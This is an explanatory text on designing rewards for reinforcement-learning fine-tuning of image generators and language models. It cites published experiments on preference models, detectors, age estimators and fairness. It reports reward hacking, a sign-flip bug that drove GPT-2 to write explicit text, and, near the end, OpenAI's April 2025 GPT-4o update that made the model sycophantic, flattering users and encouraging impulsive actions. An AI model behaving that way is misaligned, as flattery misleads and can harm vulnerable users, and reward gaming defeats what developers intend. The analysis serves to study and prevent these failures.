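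A single preference model also merges the tastes of everyone who contributed. If half the users like muted colours and half like bright ones, one score can't match both preferences. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most recorded pairs.

Generating many images and keeping the one with the highest score shows what a preference model scores highly, and it takes less compute than training on the model. Kirstain and colleagues did this with different starting noise and with phrases such as "award-winning" added to the prompt. Human raters preferred the image selected with PickScore to the image generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, and to the image selected with the aesthetics predictor 85.1% of the time. Selecting by aesthetic score apparently gave worse pictures than not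 selecting at all, possibly because some of the added phrases made the image follow the original prompt less closely, which the aesthetics predictor can't penalise. PickScore has a milder form of the same weakness. Compared with plain CLIP, it often ranks the more attractive picture higher, sometimes at the expense of what the prompt asked for.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching image generator, on PickScore with a KL penalty, and its average PickScore on test prompts rose from 21.72 to 23.31. On a separate set of prompts, its LAION aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 5.92 and its ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.28. McAllister and colleagues started from the same base model and reached a PickScore of 23.76 without a penalty, and the score from a later version of HPS also rose. The gains on other scores are encouraging, but they are not independent evidence,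 since all of these scores come from models of human taste that may share the same mistakes. When McAllister and colleagues looked at the results, they found that training on PickScore alone gave the pictures a somewhat muted look that people would recognise as AI-generated.

### Detectors and text readers

Preference models are poor at checking whether a picture contains exactly four giraffes, but an object detector can do this. The detector is a network that draws a box around each object it recognises and names it. Ordinary code can then count the boxes and compare their positions. GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether image generators follow instructions such as how many objects to draw and where, uses this method, and Liu and colleagues turned its checks into a reward.

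The counting reward gives partial credit when the count is close. The rewards for position and colour have two parts. For the prompt "a photo of a bench left of a bear", an image gets the first part if it contains the right objects in the right number, and the rest if the bench is also on the left. This lets the model learn to draw both objects before it learns where to put them.

For writing, they used a program that reads text in images, and this formula:

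r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text. N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the rendered text into the requested text. If the sign should read "OPEN DAILY" and the image shows "OPEN DALY", the edit distance is one. The requested text has ten characters, counting the space, so the reward is 0.9. If the rendered text needed ten or more edits, the reward would be zero.

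Training on these rewards produced large gains. The overall GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and text accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest:

| GenEval task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
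| Matching each colour to its object | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Because GenEval supplied both the reward and the test here, part of the gain could have come from learning what the detector tends to accept. Two further results suggest that the model also learned something general about placing objects and, to a lesser extent, counting them. When Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object and tested on 20 others, the score still rose from 0.64 to 0.90. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with other objects and relationships, the score for left-right and above-below relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, and the counting score rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The score for texture, which the reward didn't cover, fell slightly from 0.734 to 0.724.

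Later work has kept these rewards but improved the algorithm, and the scores now have little room to rise. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.97 on GenEval in 3,800 training steps, while the original algorithm took 5,600 steps to reach 0.95. Another method, AWM, reached 95% text accuracy with extended training.

Detector rewards need no human ratings, but they need prompts that a program can interpret, such as a request for four giraffes or for an exact string on a sign. Liu and colleagues therefore generated their object prompts from templates and had GPT-4o write the strings for the signs. A prompt such as "a melancholy harbour at dusk" contains nothing for a detector to count. Once the detected boxes match the prompt, nothing else in the picture affects the score, so a giraffe with five legs still counts as one giraffe.

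### Questions to a vision-language model

Ordinary prompts require a more flexible judge. Black and colleagues showed each generated image to LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and asked "what is happening in this image?" The reward was the similarity between the answer and the original prompt, as measured by BERTScore. BERTScore represents words as vectors and matches each word in one text with the closest word in the other.

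The reward was the recall version of BERTScore, which measures how well LLaVA's description of an image covers the words of the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and LLaVA answers "a dolphin on a bicycle under a blue sky". The dolphin and the bicycle raise the score, and the sky doesn't lower it. This is useful because most pictures contain things that the prompt didn't mention. But the score depends on what LLaVA mentions, so a correct detail in the image doesn't raise the score if the description leaves it out. The scores are also hard to interpret, because a small change in BERTScore can correspond to a large change in relevance.

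During training, the pictures came to match their prompts much more closely. Pictures of a duck "taking an exam" improved too, although that activity was not in the training prompts. Nearly all the images also became cartoon-like, although nobody had requested that style.

By 2026, the description had become unnecessary. McAllister and colleagues showed the image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a newer open model, and asked, "Does this image match the caption "..."? Answer Yes or No.", with the prompt in place of the dots. They didn't use the answer itself. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a number called a logit for every word it could produce, and higher logits mean more probable words. The reward compares two of them:

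r = 100 · sigmoid(logit[Yes] − logit[No]), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the probability of "Yes", in percent, if "Yes" and "No" were the only possible answers. It is 50 when the two logits are equal, 88 when the logit for "Yes" is higher by two, and 12 when it is lower by two.

Like other graded rewards, this one can separate two failures, for example when the model would answer "No" for both pictures but less confidently for one. It barely separates images near the top of the scale, where leads of five and seven, both a confident "Yes", give rewards of 99.3 and 99.9. McAllister and colleagues weight each update by the difference in reward between two images, so a pair like this hardly changes the model being trained.

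Computing the reward takes little time. On an NVIDIA H200 processor, one question took 35 milliseconds per image and PickScore took 19. Generating each image took 40 denoising steps of 13 milliseconds each, before any training updates. The question accounts for about 2% of the estimated time for a round of training. Three years earlier, Black and colleagues ran LLaVA on a separate machine with eight A100 processors.

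On OneIG-Bench, a separate benchmark, training on the question improved agreement with prompts far more than training on PickScore did. But a question about the caption doesn't measure image quality, and the images had obvious quality problems and no consistent style. When McAllister and colleagues combined the question with PickScore, they got the most reliable gains in prompt agreement. With their own algorithm, the combination also gave the best results on a separate model of human preference.

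They could also change the look of the pictures by adding another question, without collecting any data. "Is this image of professional quality?" often led to images that didn't look like photographs, while "Does this image look photorealistic?" led to mostly realistic lighting and a consistent look. The first result shows that wording matters, since a designer who wrote "professional" might well have had photographs in mind. They judged these differences by looking at sample images and did not measure them.

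In these trials, using several separate questions worked much better than using one question with several conditions. When one question covered all the conditions, the answer seemed to depend mostly on the one that was easiest to assess, and training did little for the vaguer ones.

The rewards discussed so far mostly come from different experiments with different base models. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model, Janus-Pro-1B, separately on three of them: HPS; a reward that uses the object detector Grounding DINO; and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. GPT-4o then graded the resulting images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge. For example, an image for "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should show mooncakes.

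| Reward used in training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |

HPS improved aesthetic quality the most, as expected, and ORM improved consistency the most. Training with HPS also produced vivid colours and striking backgrounds, while the detector and ORM led to simpler scenes with the object in the middle. The base model was weak and had plenty of room to improve, so it is less impressive than it looks that every reward improved every measure. On a version of Janus-Pro with seven billion parameters instead of one billion, none of the three rewards alone changed consistency by more than 0.02, but HPS and the detector together raised it from 0.434 to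 0.478. Combining rewards that measure different things seems to help even when each alone does little.

### A person in the loop

All these scores substitute for human judgment of the images, but people can also judge the images directly. The usual objection is the number of judgments required. McAllister and colleagues generated 432 pairs of images in each round of their automated runs, and image quality peaked after about 200 rounds, or 86,400 pairs. At 4.5 seconds per pair, a person would need 108 hours to judge them.

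The researchers tried it anyway, with fewer pairs. One of them judged 3,200 pairs in about four hours, an average of about 4.5 seconds per pair. The training ran for 50 rounds, so each round used about 64 judgments. It used no reward model or earlier preference data.

Their algorithm suits human judges because it learns from pairs of similar images, so a person only has to pick the better one. The researchers say four hours would have been far too little time with a method like *Flow-GRPO*.

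Every preference model has the weakness that its data came from other image generators. The choices used to train PickScore, for example, were between pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and its contemporaries. The live run avoids this weakness because a person always judges what the current model produces.

The evidence that it works is limited. McAllister and colleagues show sample images from successive rounds, for prompts such as "A cat floating inside the international space station", but no measurements and no opinions from outside judges. The run shows that a person can steer a large image generator in an afternoon, but not how the result compares with training on PickScore.

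The method has limits that better measurement wouldn't remove. The reward reflects one person's taste and leaves out whatever that person fails to notice in 4.5 seconds. Someone who sees two pictures at a time can't easily tell that the model's pictures are becoming more alike overall. The judgments are also hard to reuse. If a run goes wrong because of a bad setting, someone has to judge another 3,200 pairs, whereas a reward model can score a new run without any more human work.

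### A procedure for choosing

A short test on a few images is a better way to choose a reward than reusing the one from the last paper, and it takes less than an hour.

The designer starts by describing what they want in words, as they would to a human illustrator, and then lists what the description implies, including things too obvious to say aloud. If a shop wants "catalogue photographs of our mugs", each picture should look like a photograph and show one whole mug in the requested colour, with the handle attached, the name on the mug spelled correctly and a plain background. The shop would probably also like the pictures to differ from one another. A score for a single image can't measure variety or balance across a set, so these requirements need separate treatment.

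Then the designer generates images with the base model and sorts twenty of them by hand. Five prompts with four images each, two good and two bad, is a convenient arrangement. The images should be sorted within each prompt because training compares images generated from the same prompt. Each prompt gives four comparisons between a good image and a bad one, for a total of twenty. A score unrelated to what the designer wants would get all twenty comparisons right about once in 7,776 attempts.

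The bad images should fail in different ways. Some should be tricks that the base model would rarely produce but might learn during training. The designer can make these in an image editor. For the mugs, the bad images might include a blurred photograph, a blank white square and a mug with two handles.

The designer now tries the candidate scores, starting with those that take the least human effort, and keeps the first one that ranks the images correctly. Computing time matters less, since even a question to a vision-language model adds little. A simple score is also easier to understand when something goes wrong. For the mugs, file size looks promising because plain backgrounds compress well, but the blurred photograph and the white square would score higher than every good picture. A detector and a text reader would check the number of mugs and the spelling, but give equal scores to attached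 and detached handles. Separate questions about the handle and the background might catch the remaining faults. The designer then tests the weighted sum on the same twenty images, because a term that works alone can have little effect when combined with one whose scores vary more.

Hong and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind, and their results suggest that such a test would often prevent a wasted training run. They collected 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair shared a prompt, but one was clean and the other had visible defects, such as distorted or duplicated objects. They checked how often each reward gave the clean image the higher score, counting a tie as half.

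| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that outputs a score, and DeQA and MANIQA are networks for judging image quality. In this table, HPS is close to chance at preferring the picture with intact objects, and the aesthetics predictor tends to favor the defective one. Grounding DINO and ORM each gave both pictures the same score in about seven pairs in ten, and in those cases training on their scores would neither encourage nor discourage the defect.

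Rewording a question that fails the test can make it usable. Hong and colleagues began by asking a vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts. A program then used the images the model had misjudged to propose new wordings, and kept the ones that worked best. The final question was longer, named specific faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and included an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. With this question, the model reached an accuracy of 0.80 on the 202 pairs. The tuning needed only about 200 labelled images, but if those closely resembled the test pairs, the 0.80 somewhat overstates how well the question would work on other images.

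Twenty images are enough to reject a bad score but not to choose between two decent ones. If one score is right about 80% of the time and another about 65%, the expected difference is three comparisons out of twenty, which chance could easily reverse. The test also has to suit the objective. A score for spelling or the number of mugs should get everything right. Two people often disagree about beauty, so it makes sense to test a beauty score only on images they agree about.

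If no existing score passes, the designer can train a new reward model, which takes less data than the large collections contain. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on subsets of their data. The network they started from predicted 57.8% of human choices correctly. Training on rankings for 1,000 prompts raised this to 63.1%, and using 8,000 prompts raised it to 65.1%. In their data, 1,000 prompts gave roughly 15,000 pairs, which would take about 19 hours to judge at the pace of the live run.

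## Age, other attributes of people, and balance across many images

Many of the things people want to change in a portrait, such as age, vary by degree. An age estimator predicts the age of each face in years, and training can use that number as the reward. Developers can treat a smile, hair length or skin tone in the same way if they have a classifier or an estimator for it.

### Older, or seventy years old

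Here are three constructed rewards, with â(x) for the estimated age of the face in image x:

- r₁ = â(x)
- r₂ = −|â(x) − 70|
- r₃ = −|â(x) − 70| − λ · d(x, x_ref)

In the third, d measures how much the face in x differs from the face in a reference picture x_ref, and λ converts that difference into years.

The first reward keeps increasing with estimated age and sets no target. Under a KL penalty, the optimum multiplies a face's probability by e for every β years of estimated age, without levelling off. The ages of the generated faces therefore depend on β, or on when someone stops the training. A designer who wants faces that look like a grandmother's may get faces that look ninety, or smeared faces that the estimator puts at 110.

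The second reward has a maximum of zero and penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. If training runs too long, the faces cluster more tightly around 70 instead of growing older. The designer can also check the result by asking people how old the faces look, which is hard to do when the goal is just "older" because any increase would count as a success.

The table below covers four images that a model made by ageing a 40-year-old woman in a photograph. The last three columns show each reward after normalising within the group.

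| Estimated age | Identity penalty λ·d | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 year | −1.42 | −1.11 | −0.27 |
| 66 | 12 years | −0.23 | +1.00 | +0.42 |
| 74 | 3 years | +0.30 | +1.00 | +1.30 |
| 90 | 15 years | +1.36 | −0.88 | −1.44 |

The first reward favors the 90-year-old face. The second gives the 66-year-old and 74-year-old faces the same score, although the large identity penalty suggests that the 66-year-old face belongs to a different woman. Only the third reward scores these two faces differently.

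The second reward constrains only the estimate, leaving open the person's sex, ethnicity and expression, and whether the photograph is in colour. The third preserves whatever d measures, but it needs a reference image. A model that starts from the prompt "a portrait" has no particular person to preserve, so the designer would have to supply a photograph or use a picture from the base model. The third reward's two terms also conflict, because ageing a face by thirty years changes it.

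An age estimator that is typically off by three years can't reliably tell 69 from 71, but normalising the rewards would magnify differences this small once most of the faces are close to the target of 70. The reward −max(|â(x) − 70| − 3, 0) treats all estimates from 67 to 73 as equally good, so training ignores differences within that range.

### Moving through a frozen generator

Researchers used reinforcement learning to age faces before they used it to fine-tune diffusion models. *Automatic Face Aging in Videos via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Duong, Luu and colleagues, 2018) rewarded a system for ageing a face consistently from one video frame to the next, without using estimated age in the reward. *Learning a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Over the Latent Space* (Shubham, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) did include estimated age in the reward, and also limited how far the person's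 identity could change.

Shubham and colleagues generated faces with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an earlier kind of model that turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. Each list had 512 numbers, and the space of all such lists is called the latent space. A small move in this space usually changes the face slightly. They kept the generator's weights fixed and trained a second, much smaller network to choose the moves.

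At each step this policy network receives the current list s_t, the starting list and an instruction to go older or younger. It outputs a new direction k_new and two weights, and with the settings from the paper the next list is

s_{t+1} = s_t + 0.7 · (w₁ · k_age + w₂ · k_new)

Here k_age is a fixed direction from an earlier method, InterfaceGAN, which makes faces older (the minus sign makes them younger). The generator draws the new face, an age estimator gives its age, and a third network measures how far its features have moved from those of the original face. The policy then earns or loses points:

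| Result of the step | Points |
|---|---|
| A new five-year age band in the requested direction, identity change at most 750 | +4 |
| The same, identity change between 750 and 900 | +2 |
| Identity change above 900, or a list unlike those the generator was trained on | −25, and the attempt ends |
| Anything else | −1 |

The identity limits are squared feature distances. The researchers used two because wrinkles and thinning hair also change the features. A single limit strict enough to exclude faces that only vaguely resembled the original would also have ruled out large changes of age. The check keeps the list's squared length between 506 and 518, close to the 512 typical of the generator's training inputs. Outside that range, the generator tends to produce poor or repetitive faces.

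This reward is better specified than "older", although it has no single target age. It gives points for each age band only once, so the policy gains nothing by staying in one band. A face that starts at 22 can reach seven older bands before 60, which are worth at most 28 points in total, and one identity failure cancels nearly all of those points.

Shubham and colleagues tested their two policies on 300 new faces and compared them with moving in a straight line along the InterfaceGAN direction. A face-recognition network scored how similar the altered faces were to the originals (1 is a perfect match). For ageing, the better policy averaged 0.95 and the straight line 0.90. For making faces younger, the figures were 0.94 and 0.91. These scores don't measure how much the apparent age changed, so a method that barely altered the faces would score close to 1. Ratings from four people are more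 useful because one question asked about ageing and identity together. The raters preferred the learned policies on that question and the two others, with moderate to good agreement among themselves.

The third question was whether the person's gender stayed the same. The directions for age and gender overlap in this latent space, so moving along the straight line often turned a woman into a man as she aged. InterfaceGAN corrects this by subtracting the gender direction, which works for gender but would have to be repeated for every other attribute that might change. The learned policy preserved gender better, although its reward had no term for gender. A change of gender presumably also raised the identity distance, so a broad term such as identity can protect properties that the designer forgot to list.

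Because the generator is frozen, a bad policy can't damage it, and deleting the policy restores the original behaviour. The policy also gets a score after every step, since each list gives a finished face, whereas a diffusion model under DDPO gets one only at the end. But the policy can only find faces the generator could already draw. Most faces from this generator are between 20 and 60, so the policy probably couldn't have reached a target of 70. Fine-tuning the weights can make a rare kind of face common, and the finished model then needs no extra moves to produce it. However, the same weights serve every prompt, so a change the designer wanted in portraits can also appear in other images.

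### How accurate age estimates are

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimators that developers submit. In 2014 the best one was wrong by 4.3 years on average. According to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, the current leader is wrong by an average of 2.3 years on about 6.2 million Mexican visa photographs, and 71% of its estimates fall within three years of the true age. One recent entry did worse, with an average error of 5.7 years.

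Age estimation is less accurate for older people. The best algorithm for each age group has an average error of 0.9 years for children up to 12, 1.5 for teenagers from 13 to 17, 2.6 for adults up to 64, and 3.0 for people of 65 and over. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* recalculates the averages so that every age from 0 to 90 counts equally. The top algorithm's error then rises from 2.3 to 3.3 years, because it does worse on very old people, of whom NIST has few photographs. A reward equal to estimated age pushes a model towards generating very old faces, for which the estimates are less accurate.

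Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* reports that age estimators tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people. If an estimator judges 74-year-olds to be 70, a model that perfectly satisfies r₂ will draw people who look 74. A designer can correct for this by shifting the target, but only after comparing the estimates with human judgments.

Differences between groups are harder to correct. The same analysis found that leading algorithms tend to overestimate the ages of East Africans, while their estimates for Eastern Europeans tend to be too low or nearly unbiased. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that such gaps are shrinking in newer algorithms but haven't disappeared.

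If the age estimator's error differs between groups, training rewards the model for changing who appears in the pictures. Suppose the estimator overestimates one group's age by three years, and that group makes up 20% of the base model's faces, with the same spread of ages as everyone else. With r₁ and β = 5 years, the optimum multiplies the group's odds by exp(3/5), or about 1.8, which raises its share to 31%. With a target age of 70, this pressure fades once the estimates for faces from every group reach 70. The overestimated group would then look about three years younger than the target, which is a smaller problem.

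NIST's figures are probably optimistic for this use. They come from tests of mostly commercial products on official photographs, while a researcher is more likely to use an open network, and a fine-tuned model might produce oil paintings or faces in deep shadow. A generated face also has no true age, so the relevant error is the difference between the estimated age and the age people think the face looks.

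### Rewards for a set of images

The share of each group in a model's images can drift by accident, so a designer may want to control it directly. Miao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning* that Stable Diffusion draws almost only men when asked for "a photo of a programmer". Someone who wants half of the programmers to be women can't express this as a score for one image, because the share of women has to be measured across many images.

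If the reward is 1 for a picture of a woman and 0 for a picture of a man, the optimal model without a penalty draws only women. Adding a KL penalty with weight β can balance the two. If the base model draws 10% women for "programmer", then β = 0.455 raises their share to 50%. But for "nurse", where the base model might draw 90% women, the same β raises their share to 99%. A designer could find the right β for each prompt, but a reward that depends on a whole set of pictures makes this adjustment automatically.

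Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, used such a reward to balance skin tones. For each prompt, the model generated 16 images, and a classifier put each one into one of four classes from dark to light. The reward was the negative of a measure called statistical parity:

r = −√( Σ_a (n_a/16 − 1/4)² )

where n_a is the number of images in class a. Some possible sets score as follows:

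| Images in each of the four classes | Reward |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 |
| 7, 4, 3, 2 | −0.23 |
| 10, 4, 1, 1 | −0.46 |
| 12, 2, 1, 1 | −0.58 |
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | −0.87 |

All 16 images in a set receive the same reward, including the ones that made the set less balanced. Training still works because pictures from an underrepresented class appear more often in the better sets, so over many sets the model learns to produce more of them. Once the class exceeds a quarter of the images, extra pictures from it start to make sets worse, and the model learns to produce fewer. The reward is noisy, though. Even a perfectly balanced model would average about −0.2, because 16 random draws rarely split evenly.

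Images from the same prompt share one reward, so normalising within each prompt, as *Flow-GRPO* does, would leave no training signal. Zhang and colleagues instead generated sets of images for 128 prompts in each round and normalised the rewards across all of them.

The training prompts were captions another model had written for Pinterest pictures of people, and the researchers removed any that mentioned race or ethnicity. They then tested the model on other prompts, such as "a portrait of a police officer". The average parity measure (lower is better) fell from 0.556 to 0.453 for 100 occupations, and from 0.576 to 0.498 for 200 descriptions of people with random objects. According to the table, this is roughly a drop from 12 images in the largest class to 10, which is still well short of balance. A designer would also want to check that the model still follows a prompt that names a particular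 group, since training with this reward included no such prompts.

Balance on its own made other things worse. The model's average ImageReward score fell from 0.273 to 0.093, and a detector's score for drawing the requested objects fell from 0.098 to 0.076. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained another model on all three rewards in turn. Its ImageReward score reached 0.701, its detector score 0.182, and its parity measure 0.499, against 0.567 for the base model on the same test. (Training on ImageReward alone made the parity measure worse.)

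The paper reports that this joint model achieved over 80% of the performance of the models trained on each reward separately. That comparison uses raw scores, which include what the base model could already do. Counting only improvements over the base model, the joint model kept 84% of the gain in ImageReward, 77% of the gain in parity and 66% of the gain in the detector score. Losing a quarter or a third of an improvement still seems worthwhile to get all three.

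### Using example images to specify a mix

Statistical parity needs named classes and a classifier that recognises them. Miao and colleagues specify the mix with example photographs instead. To balance eyeglasses, they collected 25 photographs of people with glasses and 25 without. The model generates a few pictures, a network turns all the pictures into feature vectors, and one version of the reward is

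r = 2 · S(generated, examples) − S(generated, generated) − S(examples, examples)

where S is the average similarity between pairs of pictures. The first term rewards resemblance to the examples, and the second penalises generated pictures for resembling one another. The third doesn't depend on the model.

They also gave each picture its own reward, equal to the score of the whole set minus the score of the set without that picture. Suppose a set has four young generated faces and one old one, and the examples are half young and half old. For simplicity, the similarity of two faces is 1 if they belong to the same age group and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the old face lowers the set's score by 0.40, while leaving out a young one raises it by 0.10, so the old face gets +0.40 and each young face gets −0.10. This signal is much clearer than the shared reward, which may explain why sets of five were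 large enough, though sets of two or three worked less well.

For the prompt "a headshot of a person", the base model's gender imbalance was equivalent to about 89% of images showing one gender, and about 98% of its faces were young. After training for balance in each attribute, both splits were within about two percentage points of even. The researchers measured each model on only 200 images. In a sample that size, a perfectly balanced model would often miss an even split by more than two points by chance, so the small differences between their best methods mean little.

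These results look far better than those of Zhang and colleagues, but the task was easier because it involved only one prompt and two values per attribute. CLIP also supplied the features for the reward and recognised the attributes in the evaluation, so some of the apparent balance could come from cues that CLIP associates with age or gender but people don't.

Another drawback of examples is that they specify more than the designer intends. The photographs with and without glasses all came from a collection of celebrity pictures, so the reward also favors the clothes, lighting and hairstyles in that collection. A classifier for eyeglasses would ignore these things.

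The same reward can increase variety in general. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned a model that generates images of objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 50 real pictures per class as examples. At one of the settings they tried, the share of real pictures that lay within the range of the model's output rose from 40% to 49%. The share of generated pictures that looked realistic by a similar measure fell only slightly, from 82.1% to 81.3%.

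### Rewards for a whole distribution

A larger set of pictures gives a more reliable score for overall variety. Researchers often use the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the average and spread of their features. A lower FID is better, and it rises both when pictures look wrong and when they look too much alike. But a standard FID requires 50,000 generated pictures, so computing it for every update would be very slow, and it would be almost impossible to tell from a single score which pictures helped.

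Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, get around this by changing only a small part of a large set. They generate 5,000 pictures, replace 50 of them with new pictures of the same classes, and compute the FID of the altered set. The negative of that number is the reward for the 50 new pictures. The other 4,950 stay the same, so differences in reward between groups of 50 come mostly from the swapped pictures. They regenerate all 5,000 every ten training steps because the model has changed.

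SiT, a model that generates ImageNet pictures, was trained this way for 450 steps, and its FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. A similar distance, based on a different recognition network not used in the reward, fell from 230 to 165, so the model had probably not just learned the quirks of one network. The run took about 20 hours on 16 GPUs.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same model on ImageReward, which scores one picture at a time, until the score stopped rising. The model's FID rose to 34.26, its pictures became much more alike, and odd rainbow patterns appeared. A model trained on FID was bound to do better on FID, so the gap isn't a fair measure of the two rewards, but the loss of variety was visible in the pictures themselves.

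The improvement also depended on the sampler used to generate pictures after training. Policy-gradient training had used a sampler with added randomness, and most of the gain disappeared when the researchers switched to the usual deterministic sampler. In a second experiment, they used the reward to choose how to average eight saved versions of a diffusion model called EDM2, without changing its training. This allowed them to use the deterministic sampler throughout, but the scores improved less, from 3.74 to 3.52 for one model size and from 2.57 to 2.52 for another.

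An FID reward computed against ImageNet trains the model to resemble its own training data more closely, which is nearly the same goal as pretraining. It would repeat any imbalance in those photographs. To set a new objective with FID, a designer would have to assemble a different collection of real pictures, in the proportions the model should produce. The collection would need to be large, since Li and colleagues compared their 5,000 generated pictures with an equal number of real ones.

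## Rewards for text and for molecules

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text, whereas the probability of an image from a diffusion model is impractical to compute. Policy-gradient training therefore works on text without special preparation. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the model receives the reward when the text is finished.

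### Happy stories, vivid stories and summaries

OpenAI researchers used this method four years before DDPO, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They started with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they had trained further on books. The model read a short book excerpt and wrote the next 24 tokens. The researchers trained one version to write "positive and happy" continuations and another to write "vividly descriptive" ones.

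The rewards came from people. A labeler read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best, and a reward model learned to predict the choice. Its formula extends the one for pairs of images to four options:

P(labeler picks b) = exp(s_b) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3) + exp(s_4))

About 5,000 human choices were enough for each style. The policy then trained on two million continuations, roughly 400 for each choice. On 1,024 new excerpts, labelers preferred the trained model's text to the base model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Models trained on 20,000 choices did about equally well. PickScore needed over half a million judgments, but it had to cover any prompt a user might type, while each of these rewards covered one narrow quality. GPT-2 had probably also learned a good deal about mood during pretraining.

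The researchers had first tried a reward that needed no new labels, a classifier that predicts whether an Amazon product review is favorable. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with the classifier 77% of the time. Both rewards could be called "positive sentiment", but a favorable product review has little in common with a happy scene in a novel.

In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The paper shows three continuations from the happy model, and the officer smiles in all three. A smile is an easy way to make a scene happier in 24 tokens. The labelers' choices didn't have to reward grammar or relevance, because the researchers relied on a KL penalty for those. When they trained on the review classifier without the penalty, the model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!"

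Summaries were harder. The researchers collected 60,000 choices between summaries of news articles and did the same for Reddit posts. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit, though they learned to skip greetings and other preamble.

Labelers had been instructed to penalise inaccurate summaries but had no instructions about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 29 of the trained models' news summaries and 26 of their Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of each from the base model. A user who wants a true summary may well prefer the copying model. But the researchers were worried that labelers also preferred its summaries to ones written by people, 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. They suspected that some labelers were checking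 for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Labelers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained models' summaries.

### A flipped sign

At one point a change to the code reversed the reward. The training reward for a text x was

r(x) − β · log( p(x) / p_base(x) )

where r is the reward model's score and the second term is the KL penalty. Reversing the whole expression would normally produce gibberish, because the model would also earn reward for moving away from natural language. However, the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, and for the penalty the two errors evidently cancelled. In effect, the model maximised

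−r(x) − β · log( p(x) / p_base(x) )

The model therefore learned to write fluent text with the lowest possible score. The labelers' instructions said to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. They suggest letting any labeler stop a run, as Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

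A reward's ranking of outputs can be reversed, as Black and colleagues did on purpose with file size. Here, because the labelers had carefully marked unacceptable text, the reversed reward clearly favored it, and the penalty meant to keep the writing natural kept that text fluent. The problem was obvious in every output, so a person reading a few samples an hour into training would have caught it.

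### A thumbs-up as a reward

The fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was harder to see. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning combined many reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. Their relative weights shaped the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

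The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledges that this behaviour raises safety concerns, including for mental health, and says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company initially assessed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

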